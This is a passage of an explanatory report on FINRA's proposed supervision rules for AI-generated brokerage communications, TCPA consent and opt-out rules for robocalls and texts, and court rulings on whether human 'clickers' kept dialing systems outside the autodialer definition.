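FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, adds advice on supervising AI. According to FINRA, generative AI tools can be part of a reasonable supervisory system if firms vet, test and monitor them. FINRA also says firms may want company-wide processes to protect data and to deal with hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

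The same report lists risks specific to agents, and Ruppert repeats them in the post on agents. The first is that agents may act "without human validation and approval". Others are that a long chain of automated steps can be hard to trace afterwards, and that a general-purpose agent may not know enough about a specialised industry. The post creates no new requirements, but it describes several types of agent that brokerages are beginning to explore, including conversational agents that work out what a user wants, carry out tasks and reply.

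FINRA listed the lack of human approval as a risk, and seven months later it proposed letting firms decide when they need that approval. These positions are consistent if firms keep human approval for their riskier agents. But FINRA does not mention AI in any of the eight factors. The closest factor is the preparer's qualifications. For AI-generated messages, FINRA suggests that firms may consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the tool.

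FINRA also asks for comments on simpler automatic messages, such as an account balance, an order confirmation or a price alert that the customer has set up. These are mostly factual, and no human writes each one. A firm can check the wording once and then concentrate on whether the data are right, as the supplier in the payment-reminder example could with its mailing program. It can't check the wording just once if an agent writes new sentences for each client.

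### Ten thousand different emails

Suppose a brokerage's agent emails 10,000 retail clients in one week. Each email goes to one client and discusses that client's holdings, but all of them recommend the same bond fund. FINRA has not settled, in the notice or in its published answers, whether each email is correspondence or the emails together are one retail communication, but both sources contain some clues.

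The wording of the rule favours treating each email as correspondence, because each reaches only one investor. On this reading, the firm does not have to approve the emails in advance or file them, even though 10,000 people have received a recommendation to buy the same fund.

The rule's purpose supports the opposite conclusion. When FINRA defended the current classes in 2011, it argued that promotions sent to large numbers of retail investors deserve additional scrutiny. A broker cannot avoid that scrutiny by splitting a mailing into batches of 20 over two weeks. Changing a few words in each copy looks like another attempt to avoid it.

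Three of FINRA's published answers deal with similar cases:

- **Chatbots.** FINRA refers to the number of people who receive "the chatbot communications", in the plural. This could mean that a firm should add up everyone who receives a chatbot's replies, even if the replies differ. It could also mean that the firm should classify each reply by its own audience.
- **Sales scripts.** A seminar script for a large enough audience is a retail communication, like a telephone script. An agent's instructions resemble a script if they dictate the sales argument or whole phrases. But clients hear a script, whereas they never see the instructions, and the agent may depart from them.
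- **Templates.** The filing exemption for templates does not cover new arguments for buying a fund. That suggests that 10,000 emails with different reasoning are more than copies of one template, although the answer concerns filing and not how to classify a message.

The most sensible test seems to be how much text the emails share. If every email contains the same paragraph praising the fund, 10,000 investors have received it, and a cautious firm would have a principal approve it first. If the agent writes a separate case for each client and recommends different products, the argument for treating the emails as correspondence is stronger. Emails that lightly paraphrase one another fall between these cases, and language models can easily produce them.

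If the emails counted as retail communications and a principal had to read all 10,000, at two minutes each, the job would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. The firm would also have to file with FINRA any emails that promoted a mutual fund. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed an average of about 59,000 required filings a year from all firms. If each email needed its own filing, the campaign would produce about a sixth of that number.

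Under one reading of the current rule, the firm can send 10,000 recommendations with no mandatory check beforehand, and under the other, the campaign is impractical. The proposal avoids this choice because the firm's own procedures would determine whether the emails need approval, however they are classified. For example, a firm could have a principal approve the agent's instructions, test the agent on invented clients, and read every email that mentions past performance. FINRA doesn't say whether these steps would be enough.

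The classification would still matter for filing because correspondence would remain exempt. A firm that treated its agent's emails as correspondence would therefore also avoid routine review by FINRA's staff.

### What principals have let through

FINRA published figures with the proposal that provide rare evidence of how well approval works. From 2023 to 2025, its staff reviewed 177,399 retail communications that 593 firms were required to file. Firms made 299 filings on average, but the median was eight, so a small number of firms probably account for most of the total.

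| Communications that firms filed | Filings | Noncompliant filings | Noncompliant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first use | 172,898 | about 17,300 | 10% |
| Before first use, all | 4,501 | about 1,080 | 24% |
| Before first use, by firms in their first year | 1,295 | 889 | 69% |
| Before first use, with self-published fund rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 176 | 13% |

The two approximate counts come from multiplying FINRA's totals by its rounded percentages. Together they amount to about 18,000 noncompliant filings in three years.

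A principal must approve every communication before the firm files it. Unless some firms skipped this step, a qualified human had approved all of these 18,000 communications before FINRA's staff found problems with them. The staff commonly object to false or misleading language, inadequate disclosure of risks and poor presentation of investment performance. Roughly one in ten of the filed communications was therefore faulty, despite approval by someone who had passed an exam and held a registration matching the product.

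FINRA's figures don't show whether approval achieves much or little, because its staff see only the drafts that principals approved, and there is no comparison group of communications that went to FINRA without approval. If 30 of every 100 drafts are faulty and principals correct 20 of them, the staff will find 10 faulty filings in 100. They will also find 10 if 11 drafts are faulty and principals correct only one. Approval is very useful in the first case and almost useless in the second.

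FINRA also does not report how serious the violations were. It counts a filing as noncompliant if it has any violation, substantive or technical, so a minor omission counts as much as a false promise of high returns.

The filings are also not a random sample of what brokerages send. Firms must file advertisements for particular products, and ordinary fund communications make up 150,295 of the total. The figures exclude correspondence, voluntary filings and established firms' advertisements for their share-dealing services. The 10% rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for brokerages' messages in general, let alone for emails from AI agents.

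Communications that firms file before first use are noncompliant much more often than those they file afterwards, but this is entirely due to new firms, which produced 889 of the roughly 1,080 noncompliant filings made before first use. Excluding new firms, about 190 of 3,206 such filings were noncompliant, or 6%, which is lower than the rate for filings made after first use.

The 69% rate among new firms is striking because their principals must be registered too. Inexperience is one likely explanation. Another is that new firms must file everything they put out in public media, while established firms mostly file material about specific products. FINRA takes the high rate as evidence that its first-year review is useful, and wants new firms to get a full year of it. On average, a new firm made its first filing 111 business days after joining, more than five months into its filing year.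 Of 339 new firms, only 153 filed anything.

Under the proposal, new firms would still file public advertising before use, so a principal would have to approve it first. But a promotional email to 30 clients does not go out in public media, so a firm in its first month could decide for itself whether the email needs a principal's approval. The filing figures give little reason to trust new firms with that decision.

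FINRA's figures also offer only weak support for its plan to let firms publish advertisements with fund rankings before filing them. FINRA calls the 13% noncompliance rate for these advertisements relatively low, comparing it with 24% for all filings made before first use. But new firms inflate the 24% figure. Ordinary fund communications are a better comparison because firms already file them after first use. FINRA found 14,479 of those noncompliant, or just under 10%, so advertisements with rankings were noncompliant about 40% more often.

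The number of noncompliant advertisements is small, about 59 a year. FINRA's staff also reduced their average review time for communications filed after first use from 38 business days in 2023 to 15 in 2025. At that pace, a firm that waited the full 10 business days to file could still have a misleading ranking in circulation for five weeks before hearing from FINRA. FINRA concedes that investors could act on false information in the meantime.

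FINRA asked commenters to support their views with data. The most useful data would show how many drafts principals reject or correct, and how serious the faults are. Rule 2210 does not require firms to record this, so many may not have the data.

### Industry, investors and state regulators

Several people who commented on the notice support risk-based supervision but think FINRA has left out the difficult parts. Gupta (2026), in *Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210*, goes furthest. Sarthak Gupta, a data scientist who works on financial models and wrote in a personal capacity, argues that reviewing a person's draft is a reasonable control but reviewing one of a model's ten thousand drafts is "theater", so firms have to supervise the model instead of each message.

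Gupta would apply the methods banks use to control the models behind their financial decisions. Before using a system, a firm would test it for prohibited claims, misleading performance figures and missing risk warnings. It would then monitor the live output and set thresholds for acting on problems. People would review high-risk messages, such as performance claims or promotions for complex products, and a sample of the rest. Staff independent of the sales desk would assess the system and document its known failures for FINRA's examiners.

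This is much more specific than the eight factors, and it would give examiners something to inspect. It would also require firms to know which messages are high-risk before they go out. Matt Collins, who generally supports the proposal, asks whether a firm must review every item to categorise its risk when someone there produces a large volume of podcasts, videos or AI-generated text, or whether it can rely on a documented sampling method.

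The problem is especially awkward for AI agents because a firm can classify a fixed template once, but can classify an agent's email only after it is written. If a person has to read each email to decide whether it needs approval, the firm saves almost no work. If a program decides, the protection depends on how often it mistakes a recommendation for harmless information. FINRA already allows firms to screen correspondence with software as long as a principal is responsible for the criteria, so a similar arrangement seems the most likely outcome. Collins wants FINRA to publish worked examples, and Jaime Arroyave, who has worked on compliance technology at a brokerage, also finds too little guidance on how to govern the tools that firms would use.

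ICFDT (2026), which issues credentials to derivatives professionals, objects to how FINRA wants firms to consider the preparer's qualifications. A supervisor can see from a message whether it contains performance data, but not whether a paid promoter is competent. ICFDT predicts that firms will copy this factor into their manuals and then ignore it. It wants firms to give more weight to qualifications that an independent body can confirm and withdraw. ICFDT sells such qualifications and acknowledges that it would benefit.

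Its point about AI holds regardless of that interest. ICFDT argues that when a system generates the text, firms may end up assessing "whoever pressed the button". It wants firms to assess the person who validated the output or supervised its validation, and to name that person in their records. Without such a record, an examiner who finds a misleading email from an AI agent may not be able to tell whether anyone competent checked the system.

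Larger groups set out their positions in 2025, when FINRA asked for views on its rules in general. SIFMA, the brokerage industry's trade association, welcomed the effort to modernise them (*Regulatory Notice 25-04*, 2025). NASAA (2025), the association of state securities regulators, was more worried about technology. It warned that AI systems can give false or misleading information, and that firms could cause significant harm by using tools they do not fully understand, vet and test. NASAA's letter answered an earlier notice, a year before FINRA proposed to end mandatory approval.

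NASAA, the state regulators' association, and PIABA, a bar association for lawyers who represent investors, also opposed FINRA's separate amendment on performance projections, but the SEC had approved it by 26 October 2026, as Almazora reports. PIABA considers most projections inherently misleading, and NASAA objected that the text of the rule contained too few protections for retail investors. NASAA's criticism also fits Notice 26-14. FINRA agrees with NASAA that firms should vet and test their AI tools, but it says so in its guidance and in the discussion around the proposal, not in the eight factors that would become part of the rule. An investor advocate could reasonably ask FINRA to make testing a binding condition for any firm that lets an AI system send promotions without a principal's prior approval.

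## How the Telephone Consumer Protection Act makes callers get consent

Under FINRA's rule, the brokerage decides whether to send a message, either through a principal or under a written procedure. The TCPA gives that decision to the recipient, who can sue a caller for not getting consent and collect damages without proving that the call caused harm.

### Which calls and texts need consent

The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* sets the same consent requirement for mobile phones, emergency lines and hospital patients' rooms. For home landlines, a caller needs consent only to play an artificial or prerecorded voice. Courts are beginning to question the FCC's view that a text counts as a call, according to Mondaq's *FCC Delays Revoke All Consent Rule for Robocalls and Text Messages*.

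Unlike the statute, the FCC's rule, 47 CFR 64.1200, treats sales robocalls differently from informational ones. The eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, the online text of that rule, requires prior express written consent for a robocall that includes an advertisement or sales pitch. A robocall that only gives information requires prior express consent, which the recipient can give orally.

| Message | To a mobile phone | To a home landline |
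|---|---|---|
| Artificial or prerecorded voice, with advertising | Written consent | Written consent |
| Artificial or prerecorded voice, information only | Oral or written consent | No consent for up to three calls in 30 days |
| Text from an autodialer, with advertising | Written consent | Does not apply |
| Text from an autodialer, information only | Oral or written consent | Does not apply |
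| Live call that a person dials by hand | No consent under the robocall rules | No consent under the robocall rules |

Written consent means a signed paper or electronic agreement that authorises a particular seller to send advertisements by autodialer or artificial voice to a particular telephone number. The agreement must disclose this clearly and tell people that they can buy the product without signing. Charities, and health care providers sending health messages, need only ordinary consent for calls to mobile phones, even when those calls would otherwise count as marketing.

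A person who dials by hand and speaks live needs no consent under these provisions, but sales calls still face other limits. The caller may not ring a home before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. The caller also may not ring anyone on the national do-not-call registry, unless that person has given written permission, knows the caller personally, or has bought something from the seller in the past 18 months or made an enquiry in the past three months.

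The wording of a message therefore determines which kind of consent the sender needs, even though the recipient never approves that wording. If the widget supplier's AI agent phones a customer's mobile about an unpaid invoice, the supplier probably has sufficient consent if the customer gave it that number. But if the agent adds a sentence about mini-widgets, the call "includes or introduces an advertisement", and the supplier needs the customer's signed consent.

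The FCC has exempted some messages to mobile phones from the consent requirement, as long as they cost the recipient nothing and do not count against the recipient's plan. A delivery company may send one notice per package, or more if it needs a signature and nobody is home. A bank may warn of suspected fraud or a data breach in up to three messages per event over three days. A hospital may send appointment reminders and lab results, but only one message a day and three a week, and none about billing. A prison telephone service may contact someone to set up payment after a collect call fails.

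Under these exemptions, callers don't need the recipient's consent, but the FCC limits the purpose, length and frequency of their messages. A text should generally fit in 160 characters. If a bank's AI agent added a line about a savings account to a fraud alert, the bank would lose the exemption and need consent.

### What it costs to skip consent

Anyone who receives an unlawful robocall can sue for $500 per violation or for the actual loss, whichever is greater. If the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly, the court may award up to three times that amount. A judge must award the $500 even if they think one unwanted text did about ten cents' worth of harm.

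Suppose a business's system texts an offer to 10,000 mobile phones. The recipients all filled in the same web form, but the form lacked the required disclosure, so none of them gave valid written consent. Suppose also that the court accepts that a text is a call and that the system is an autodialer, though the autodialer finding is far from certain for a system that works through a stored customer list.

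| What the business sent | Violations | At $500 each | At up to $1,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text to each of the 10,000 | 10,000 | $5 million | $15 million |
| One text a week for four weeks | 40,000 | $20 million | $60 million |
| One text each, with valid consent from 98% | 200 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

The last row shows what a careful business faces. Some of its customers will have changed their numbers, and the new holders of those numbers never agreed to be called. For this reason, the FCC runs a database of reassigned numbers, and a caller who checks it gets some legal protection if the database is wrong.

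The amounts grow with every message, so the exposure is greater for systems that send messages quickly. A person who misunderstands the rule can make perhaps a hundred unlawful calls in a day, while a system with the same misunderstanding can call the whole customer list in a few hours. If an AI agent phones those customers in a synthetic voice, the business cannot defend itself by arguing that its system is not an autodialer.

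Few people would hire a lawyer over $500, but a lawyer can bring a class action worth millions for all 10,000 recipients. The FCC can also impose penalties, with up to $10,000 extra if the caller intended to break the law.

The Act is more lenient toward sellers who call people on the do-not-call registry. The people called can sue only after a second call within 12 months, they receive up to $500, and the seller has a defence if it took due care to set up reasonable procedures to prevent such calls. The robocall provision has no such defence, so a business that trained its staff well and tested its software still owes $500 for each robocall made without consent, although its efforts may help it avoid the tripled amount.

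### A free-speech challenge

A consent requirement stops speech before anyone has heard it, and callers have challenged this one under the First Amendment. In 2015 Congress gave them new grounds for a challenge by exempting calls to collect debts owed to the federal government or guaranteed by it. The American Association of Political Consultants, whose members wanted to make political robocalls to mobile phones, argued that the government was now favouring one kind of speech over another, because a robocaller no longer needed consent to ask someone to repay a federal student loan but still needed it to ask them to support a candidate.

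The Supreme Court decided the case, *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants*, in 2020. Six of the nine justices found that the debt exception was unconstitutional. The consultants wanted the Court to strike down the whole ban on robocalls to mobile phones, but seven justices voted to remove only the exception. The consultants therefore still needed consent to make these calls, and government debt collectors now needed it too. The exception still appears in the U.S. Code.

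The general duty to get consent therefore survived, but an exception based on the subject of the call did not. A law that required human approval for only some of an AI agent's messages could face the same objection if it selected those messages by topic. The FCC's exemptions for banks and hospitals also depend on content, and a caller outside them could make the same argument as the consultants.

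### How people give consent

The Act does not define prior express consent. The FCC has spent three decades adding details about what it requires, and courts have removed some of them since January 2025.

The signature requirement dates from the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2012). Before then, a telemarketer could rely on ordinary consent for a robocall to a mobile phone. The FCC required a signature only for sales calls and kept "flexibility in the form of consent needed" for informational calls.

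The next dispute was over how many callers one signature could cover. Websites that compare insurance or loans often earn money as lead generators, collecting people's details and selling them to companies looking for customers. A visitor who ticks one box to see quotes may agree to calls from a long list of "marketing partners". The FCC wrote a rule to stop this. According to Debevoise's *The Eleventh Circuit Invalidates TCPA Rules* (2025), people would have had to consent to one company at a time, and the calls would have had to be "logically and topically" related to the interaction in which they consented. Someone who filled in a form about car insurance could not have received robocalls about solar panels based on that consent.

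A federal appeals court struck down the rule in *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC* on 24 January 2025, three days before it was due to take effect. The court held that the FCC had "impermissibly exceeded its statutory authority" by adding conditions to the prior express consent that the statute requires (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FCC's TCPA One-to-One Consent Rule*). The FCC repealed the rule that July. Ticking one box can still authorise many callers, so the person who gives consent may not know who will call.

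The Supreme Court then weakened the FCC's position more generally in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025). A chiropractor had sued over unwanted advertising faxes, and the FCC had said that the Act did not cover faxes received through an online service. Lower courts had treated such FCC interpretations as binding in private lawsuits. The Court held that trial judges are not bound by them and must decide independently what the Act means.

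A court may now reject an FCC reading that protects recipients, such as the view that a text is a call, or one that protects callers, such as the view that people who give out their number have agreed to robocalls on it. A business that follows the FCC's rules exactly can therefore be less sure than before that a judge will agree with the FCC.

A court soon rejected the written-consent rule in one such case, *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX* (2026). Radley Bradford had put his mobile number on a contract he signed with a Texas pest-control company. The company made prerecorded calls to him about "renewal inspections", he booked the inspections, and he renewed the contract four times. He then sued because he had never given written consent to the calls. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod ruled against him for a unanimous panel on 25 February 2026.

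Congress passed the Act in 1991 without defining express consent, so the court consulted a 1990 law dictionary, which allowed for oral or written consent. The Act does not distinguish between sales calls and other calls. The court concluded that oral consent is enough for both, regardless of the FCC's regulation.

The court's reasoning was weaker when it decided that Bradford had consented. The same dictionary entry describes express consent as "requiring no inference or implication". Bradford had given his number so the company could contact him, and apparently expected appointment reminders. The court found that he had also consented to calls that led to renewals, partly because he never limited the use of his number, never objected and kept renewing, which looks a good deal like inference. Bradford argued that giving a number is only implied consent, but he raised the point too late, and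 the court said it would have failed anyway.

*Bradford* binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Fifth Circuit Holds TCPA Does Not Require Prior Express Written Consent*, 2026). The FCC's regulation has not been repealed and still applies where courts have not rejected it. Bond and Ricci (2026) point out in *TCPA Reset* that state laws may also require a signature. They advise companies to document oral consent carefully, since a company that cannot prove consent is no better off than one that never had it. A business that calls customers across the country will probably still find it easiest to keep collecting signatures.

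### How people withdraw consent

The Act does not specify how people can withdraw consent to robocalls. In 2015 the FCC ruled that they could do so in any reasonable way that made their wish clear, and that callers could not limit them to a method the caller chose. In 2024 it listed some methods that always count, including pressing a key during a call and replying "stop", "quit" or "unsubscribe" to a text.

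The 2024 order also contained a much more disputed provision, known as "revoke all". If a customer withdrew consent in response to one message, the company had to stop every robocall and text that needed consent, on every subject. Someone who replied "stop" to a utility's payment reminder would also stop receiving its notices of power cuts.

Banks asked for more time, and the FCC postponed this provision from April 2025 to April 2026, and then to 31 January 2027. In September 2025, the American Bankers Association and the National Consumer Law Center sent a joint letter that asked the FCC to reconsider. The Center represents low-income consumers and usually opposes the banks on such matters. In June 2026, the two groups sent another joint letter with ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors.

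Their reasons partly overlapped. Both sides thought that people who reply "stop" often mean "stop these messages", and might not realise they would also lose messages they wanted. The banks also complained about cost, because a large company may send texts, calls and alerts through separate systems, and an opt-out in one would have to reach all the others.

The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a public draft of the order that replaced "revoke all", reports that bankers cited a survey in which 62% of respondents were concerned that the provision would make their bank stop all messages, including fraud alerts. The survey isn't strong evidence, because it records people's worries about a rule, not what they meant the last time they typed "stop". The fraud-alert example is also a little overstated, since the 2024 order allowed exempt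 messages to continue after a revocation, and fraud alerts that met the FCC's conditions were exempt. The banks argued more convincingly that those conditions were narrow, because a bank could use the exemption only for numbers that the customer had given it directly.

The FCC released the final order, FCC 26-67, on 1 October 2026, and it took effect on 25 November. The law firm Wiley summarises the changes in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026). A company may now treat an opt-out from an informational message as covering only that category of message, so a customer can stop payment reminders and keep receiving security codes. An opt-out from a marketing message ends all marketing robocalls and texts from that caller.

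The company may also choose one or more of three ways for people to opt out: a key press or spoken command during a robocall, a standard word such as "stop" in reply to a text, or a website or telephone number that it provides for opt-outs. It must disclose its choice clearly in the call or text, and can then ignore opt-outs made any other way. A company that chooses none of the three must honour any reasonable request.

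The order also makes fraud alerts easier to send. In the draft, the FCC proposed to let banks use a number from a family member authorised on the account, from the customer's own call to the bank, or from another financial institution's records.

For most people, the new category rule preserves what companies were already doing, because "revoke all" never took effect. The exclusive method is the bigger practical change. Until November, a company had to stop texting a customer who asked it to by email or through a clerk. Now that request may have no legal effect if the company has told customers to reply "stop".

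Companies wanted an exclusive opt-out method for two reasons. Staff had to read unusual requests, which was slow and expensive, and one commenter said that some people deliberately avoided the simple opt-out and used ambiguous phrases so that they could sue when the company missed them. The Consumer Law Center also supported an exclusive method, provided it was easy, automated and clearly disclosed. In *Proposed rule change would have ended the right to tell robocallers* (2025), the Center had criticized an earlier FCC plan that it thought would remove people's right to say "stop calling", and welcomed the FCC's retreat, so its support for an exclusive method was not simply a concession to industry.

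The argument about cost is weaker than it was a few years ago, because a language model can recognise "please leave my mother alone, she's in hospital" as an opt-out for a fraction of a cent. A business whose AI agent can negotiate a payment plan with customers can hardly claim that it needs the word "stop" to recognise an opt-out. The risk of ambiguous phrases is more serious, because even a good model will misread some of them, and each text sent after a missed opt-out could cost $500.

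The consumer groups wanted the FCC to allow category opt-outs only if companies also offered an automated way to stop everything at once. The FCC postponed that decision and asked for comments on it. It also sought comments on proposals to shorten the deadline for honouring an opt-out from ten business days to seven and to require that people can always opt out by replying to a text. Comments were due on 25 November and replies on 28 December.

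Without a single way to stop all messages, the number of opt-outs a consumer needs depends on how a company defines its categories. The FCC's draft gives examples, such as appointment reminders and fraud alerts, but does not explain how finely a company may divide its messages. A company with 12 categories could require 12 opt-outs. Categories are also hard to apply to messages that an AI agent writes freely. If one text reminds a customer of a bill, mentions a delivery and recommends a product, it isn't obvious which categories a reply of "stop" covers, or which later messages would therefore be unlawful.

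A court might not accept the new arrangement, because the statute requires consent but does not mention exclusive methods for ending it. After *McLaughlin*, someone who clearly told a company by email to stop, but kept receiving texts, could ask a judge to rule that the consent had ended, regardless of the FCC's order.

### Whether the consent rules work

Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or about 13 per person and 1,600 every second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). Automated texts rose from an estimated average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to an estimated 19.2 billion in December 2023. Unwanted calls are the FCC's largest source of consumer complaints, with about 135,000 complaints in 2023.

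These figures do not show that consent law has failed. The 4.2 billion calls include pharmacy reminders and school closure notices that people agreed to receive, and nobody has measured how many calls businesses would make if they did not need consent. Complaints are a poor measure too, since most people hang up without filing one.

The Research Service reports that illegal robocallers rarely pay their fines. The FCC cannot sue to collect its penalties, so it must refer unpaid ones to the Department of Justice, which often cannot find the callers or has more urgent cases. Between January 2018 and November 2023, the FCC referred nine cases, and the department actively pursued collection in two. Neither agency collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023. In 2024, the department obtained a $9.9 million penalty against a man in Idaho over thousands of calls with false caller IDs. In another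 case that year, a company agreed to a $10 million penalty for helping to make billions of illegal calls, but the government suspended payment because the company had no money.

Private lawsuits have the same limitation, because recipients cannot sue a caller they cannot find. About 90% of all robocalls appear to come from within the United States, but research cited by the Research Service suggests that a large share of the illegal ones, possibly most, come from overseas.

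The law works on callers who are inclined to obey it. Banks, utilities and hospitals spent two years lobbying over the exact meaning of "stop", which suggests they intended to comply. They build opt-out systems, keep records of consent and pay lawyers to check both. Scammers who pretend to be the tax office do none of this. In 2025 Americans reported losing more than $3.5 billion to impostors like these, who most often made contact by automated text.

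Consumer advocates and industry agree that scams and abusive robocalls are a significant problem that needs action. In *Reply Comments* (2026), the National Consumer Law Center and three other consumer groups told the FCC that commenters overwhelmingly held this view. Advocates and industry disagree more about whether to tighten the rules for lawful callers, who are probably the only callers that tighter rules would affect.

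For the others, regulators have turned to the telephone companies. Since 2021, large phone companies have had to attach a digital signature to calls on internet-based networks to confirm that the caller is entitled to use the number displayed. The signature does not show whether the recipient consented or what the caller will say, and only about 45% of calls carry the full signature. Texts have no equivalent system. The signatures are partly credited with a fall of about 11% in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls between 2021 and 2022.

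The FCC also keeps a database of phone companies that have certified their efforts against robocalls. If the FCC removes a company, other networks must refuse that company's calls. In August 2025 it removed nearly 1,400 companies. Unlike a fine, removal stops calls from arriving, and the FCC doesn't have to find the person who made them. But a company's honest customers lose service along with the fraudsters.

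Work against illegal robocalls was still expanding in November 2026. On 19 November the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers, partly to prevent scam calls (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). The same month, 49 attorneys general sent the FCC suggestions for strengthening its efforts, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*. The article puts the number of illegal robocalls at billions a month.

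## When a human click took calls outside the robocall law

A company whose own staff speak to customers can avoid the consent rule for calls to mobile phones, and the damages for breaking it, if its dialing equipment is not an autodialer. From 2003 until 2021, whether equipment counted as an autodialer often depended on whether a person took part in placing each call, so debt collectors and telemarketers paid people to take part by clicking.

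### How the definition came to depend on a person

In 1991, Congress defined an autodialer as equipment with the capacity "to store or produce telephone numbers to be called ...", and to dial those numbers. A random generator makes up numbers and a sequential one counts through them in order, so either can reach people the caller has never heard of. The definition does not mention human involvement.

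The FCC first read the definition narrowly. In 1992 it said the definition did not cover speed dialing, and in 1995 it distinguished equipment that generates numbers from equipment that calls specific numbers someone has programmed into it. Hilton Grand Vacations, a timeshare seller, cites both orders in the *Brief in Opposition* (2021) it filed at the Supreme Court to defend its own calls.

By 2003 many telemarketers used predictive dialers instead. A predictive dialer works through a list of real customers, calling several at once and using an algorithm to estimate how many staff will be free when people answer. The FCC decided that these machines were autodialers too, because they shared the older machines' "basic function" of dialing numbers "without human intervention", and it repeated this in 2008. The phrase "without human intervention" is not in the statute, but many courts treated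 the FCC's orders as binding, so a company with a customer list could avoid the definition by adding a human step to the process.

In a 2015 order, the FCC made the test harder to apply. It said equipment counted as an autodialer if new software could turn it into one, and that the role of human intervention was a "case-by-case determination" (quoted in Federal Bar Association, 2018). It also refused to confirm that a dialer falls outside the definition if it cannot dial without a person. A federal appeals court in Washington set this part of the order aside in 2018, in *ACA Int'l v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n*. Judge Srinivasan found the FCC's statements about human intervention "difficult to square" with each other, and objected that its reading of "capacity" would make every smartphone an autodialer. But he also thought the word "automatic" implied non-manual dialing, so trial courts kept using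 the human intervention test.

### Clickers and closers

LiveVox, which runs calling software for debt collectors and other businesses, sold a system called Human Call Initiator. *Meier v. Allied Interstate, LLC* (2020), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, contains the fullest description of it.

1. The debt collector uploads a file of telephone numbers and customer records, chooses a dialer and other settings, and presses "play".
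2. If a "closer", the employee who will talk to the customer, is logged in and free, the software displays telephone numbers to another worker, the "clicker".
3. The clicker clicks one number, and the system dials it.
4. A server detects whether a person or an answering machine has picked up.
5. If it is a person, the software routes the call to a closer.

LiveVox also sold an automated dialer that used the same database and worked in much the same way, but without the clicker. A client could move a campaign from one dialer to the other by stopping it, choosing the other dialer from a drop-down menu and pressing "play" again. The judge in *Meier* accepted that switching took very little effort, but still treated the two dialers as separate equipment because they used different queueing software and different servers.

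Hilton's system was similar. The clicker saw a customer's name and number, a button labelled "Make Call", and the numbers of sellers talking, sellers free and customers on hold. Apart from the customer's details, the information that Hilton Grand Vacations lists was about staffing. The company told the Supreme Court that businesses could either keep automated dialers and risk lawsuits, or use "more expensive, less efficient equipment" that required a person, and that it had chosen the second.

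### Which clicks the courts accepted

In early 2015 the debt collector Stellar Recovery repeatedly called Eduardo Pozo by mistake while looking for someone who owed money to Dish Network. Pozo owed nothing and had never agreed to the calls. One company log lists 46 calls in under eight weeks, another record shows 16, and Stellar admitted to 17. Pozo testified that he told the company six times that he was not the debtor and that it should stop. He also wrote to Stellar on 3 March. The calls stopped in mid-April, after his lawyer wrote to the company.

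The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected Pozo's robocall claim in *Pozo v. Stellar Recovery Collection Agency, Inc.* (2016). Stellar's clickers saw a dialogue box for each number and a dashboard of free closers and calls in progress. The judge found it decisive that the system could not place a call until a clicker had confirmed it in the box. He noted that clickers could time calls so that a closer would be ready, but he did not discuss whether a clicker could have known that the number belonged to the wrong man.

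In *Meier*, another collector, Allied Interstate, called one number 77 times in a month while trying to reach a Mr Chapman. Richard Meier said the phone was his. Allied placed at least 10,000 calls a day through its clickers. The opinion does not give the number of clickers or their speed. Over an eight-hour day, one person would have had to click about every three seconds, or ten people about every half-minute each. The judge acknowledged that one click might seem minimal, but thought the clicks together amounted to real intervention because each call needed its own click.

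Two other plaintiffs challenged the human click itself. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *District of New Jersey Grants Summary Judgment in Favor of Defendant* (2019), Maurice Collins argued that the intervention was not "meaningful" because the person clicking could not choose, decline or skip a number. The court ruled against him. In *Michele Ammons v. Diversified Adjustment Service, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2019), the plaintiff argued that LiveVox had put "an unnecessary person into the process" only to avoid liability. The judge replied that an autodialer must be able to dial automatically, and that this system could not. By the end of 2018, the law firm Sessions had counted at least nine rulings in favour of the system and none against, in *LiveVox HCI Is Still Not an Autodialer So Stop Asking*.

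Melanie Glasser, who sued Hilton over sales calls, argued through an expert that a person's click only put a number in a queue and that software on a server did the dialing. In *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations Company, LLC* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida responded that the deciding factor was the person's part in starting the call. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the result in *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations Company, LLC* (2020), comparing the person clicking to someone who tells a smartphone to call a stored contact. But a smartphone user has usually decided whom to call and why, while Hilton's software chose the customer.

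In the same appeal, the court upheld triple damages for Tabitha Evans, a student loan borrower who had received 13 recorded calls after withdrawing her consent. The defence did not cover those calls because they used a recorded voice, which made the servicer's dialing method irrelevant.

Courts did not always accept a click as enough human intervention to take a message outside the robocall law. La Boom Disco, a nightclub, sent promotional texts through a program in which one click on "send" launched a campaign of hundreds of messages. The trial judge thought the click was enough, but the appeals court in New York reversed the decision in *Duran v. La Boom Disco* (2020), as Hinshaw's *La Boom Second Circuit Detonates Expanding Circuit Split Over Auto Dialer Definition* describes. The appeals court reasoned that clicking "send" was different from entering a number to send an individual message,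 according to Akin Gump's *Second Circuit Decision Widens Circuit Split in TCPA Landscape*. In a passage that the law firm Severson quotes, the court admitted that the line was hard to draw because every system needs a person at some point.

The judge in *Pozo* relied on several earlier rulings, including *Jenkins*, *Gaza* and *Gragg*. Across these and the other cases, the human role could vary considerably without changing the result.

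| Case | What the person did | Autodialer? |
|---|---|---|
| *Jenkins* | Chose the recipient, wrote the text and sent it | No |
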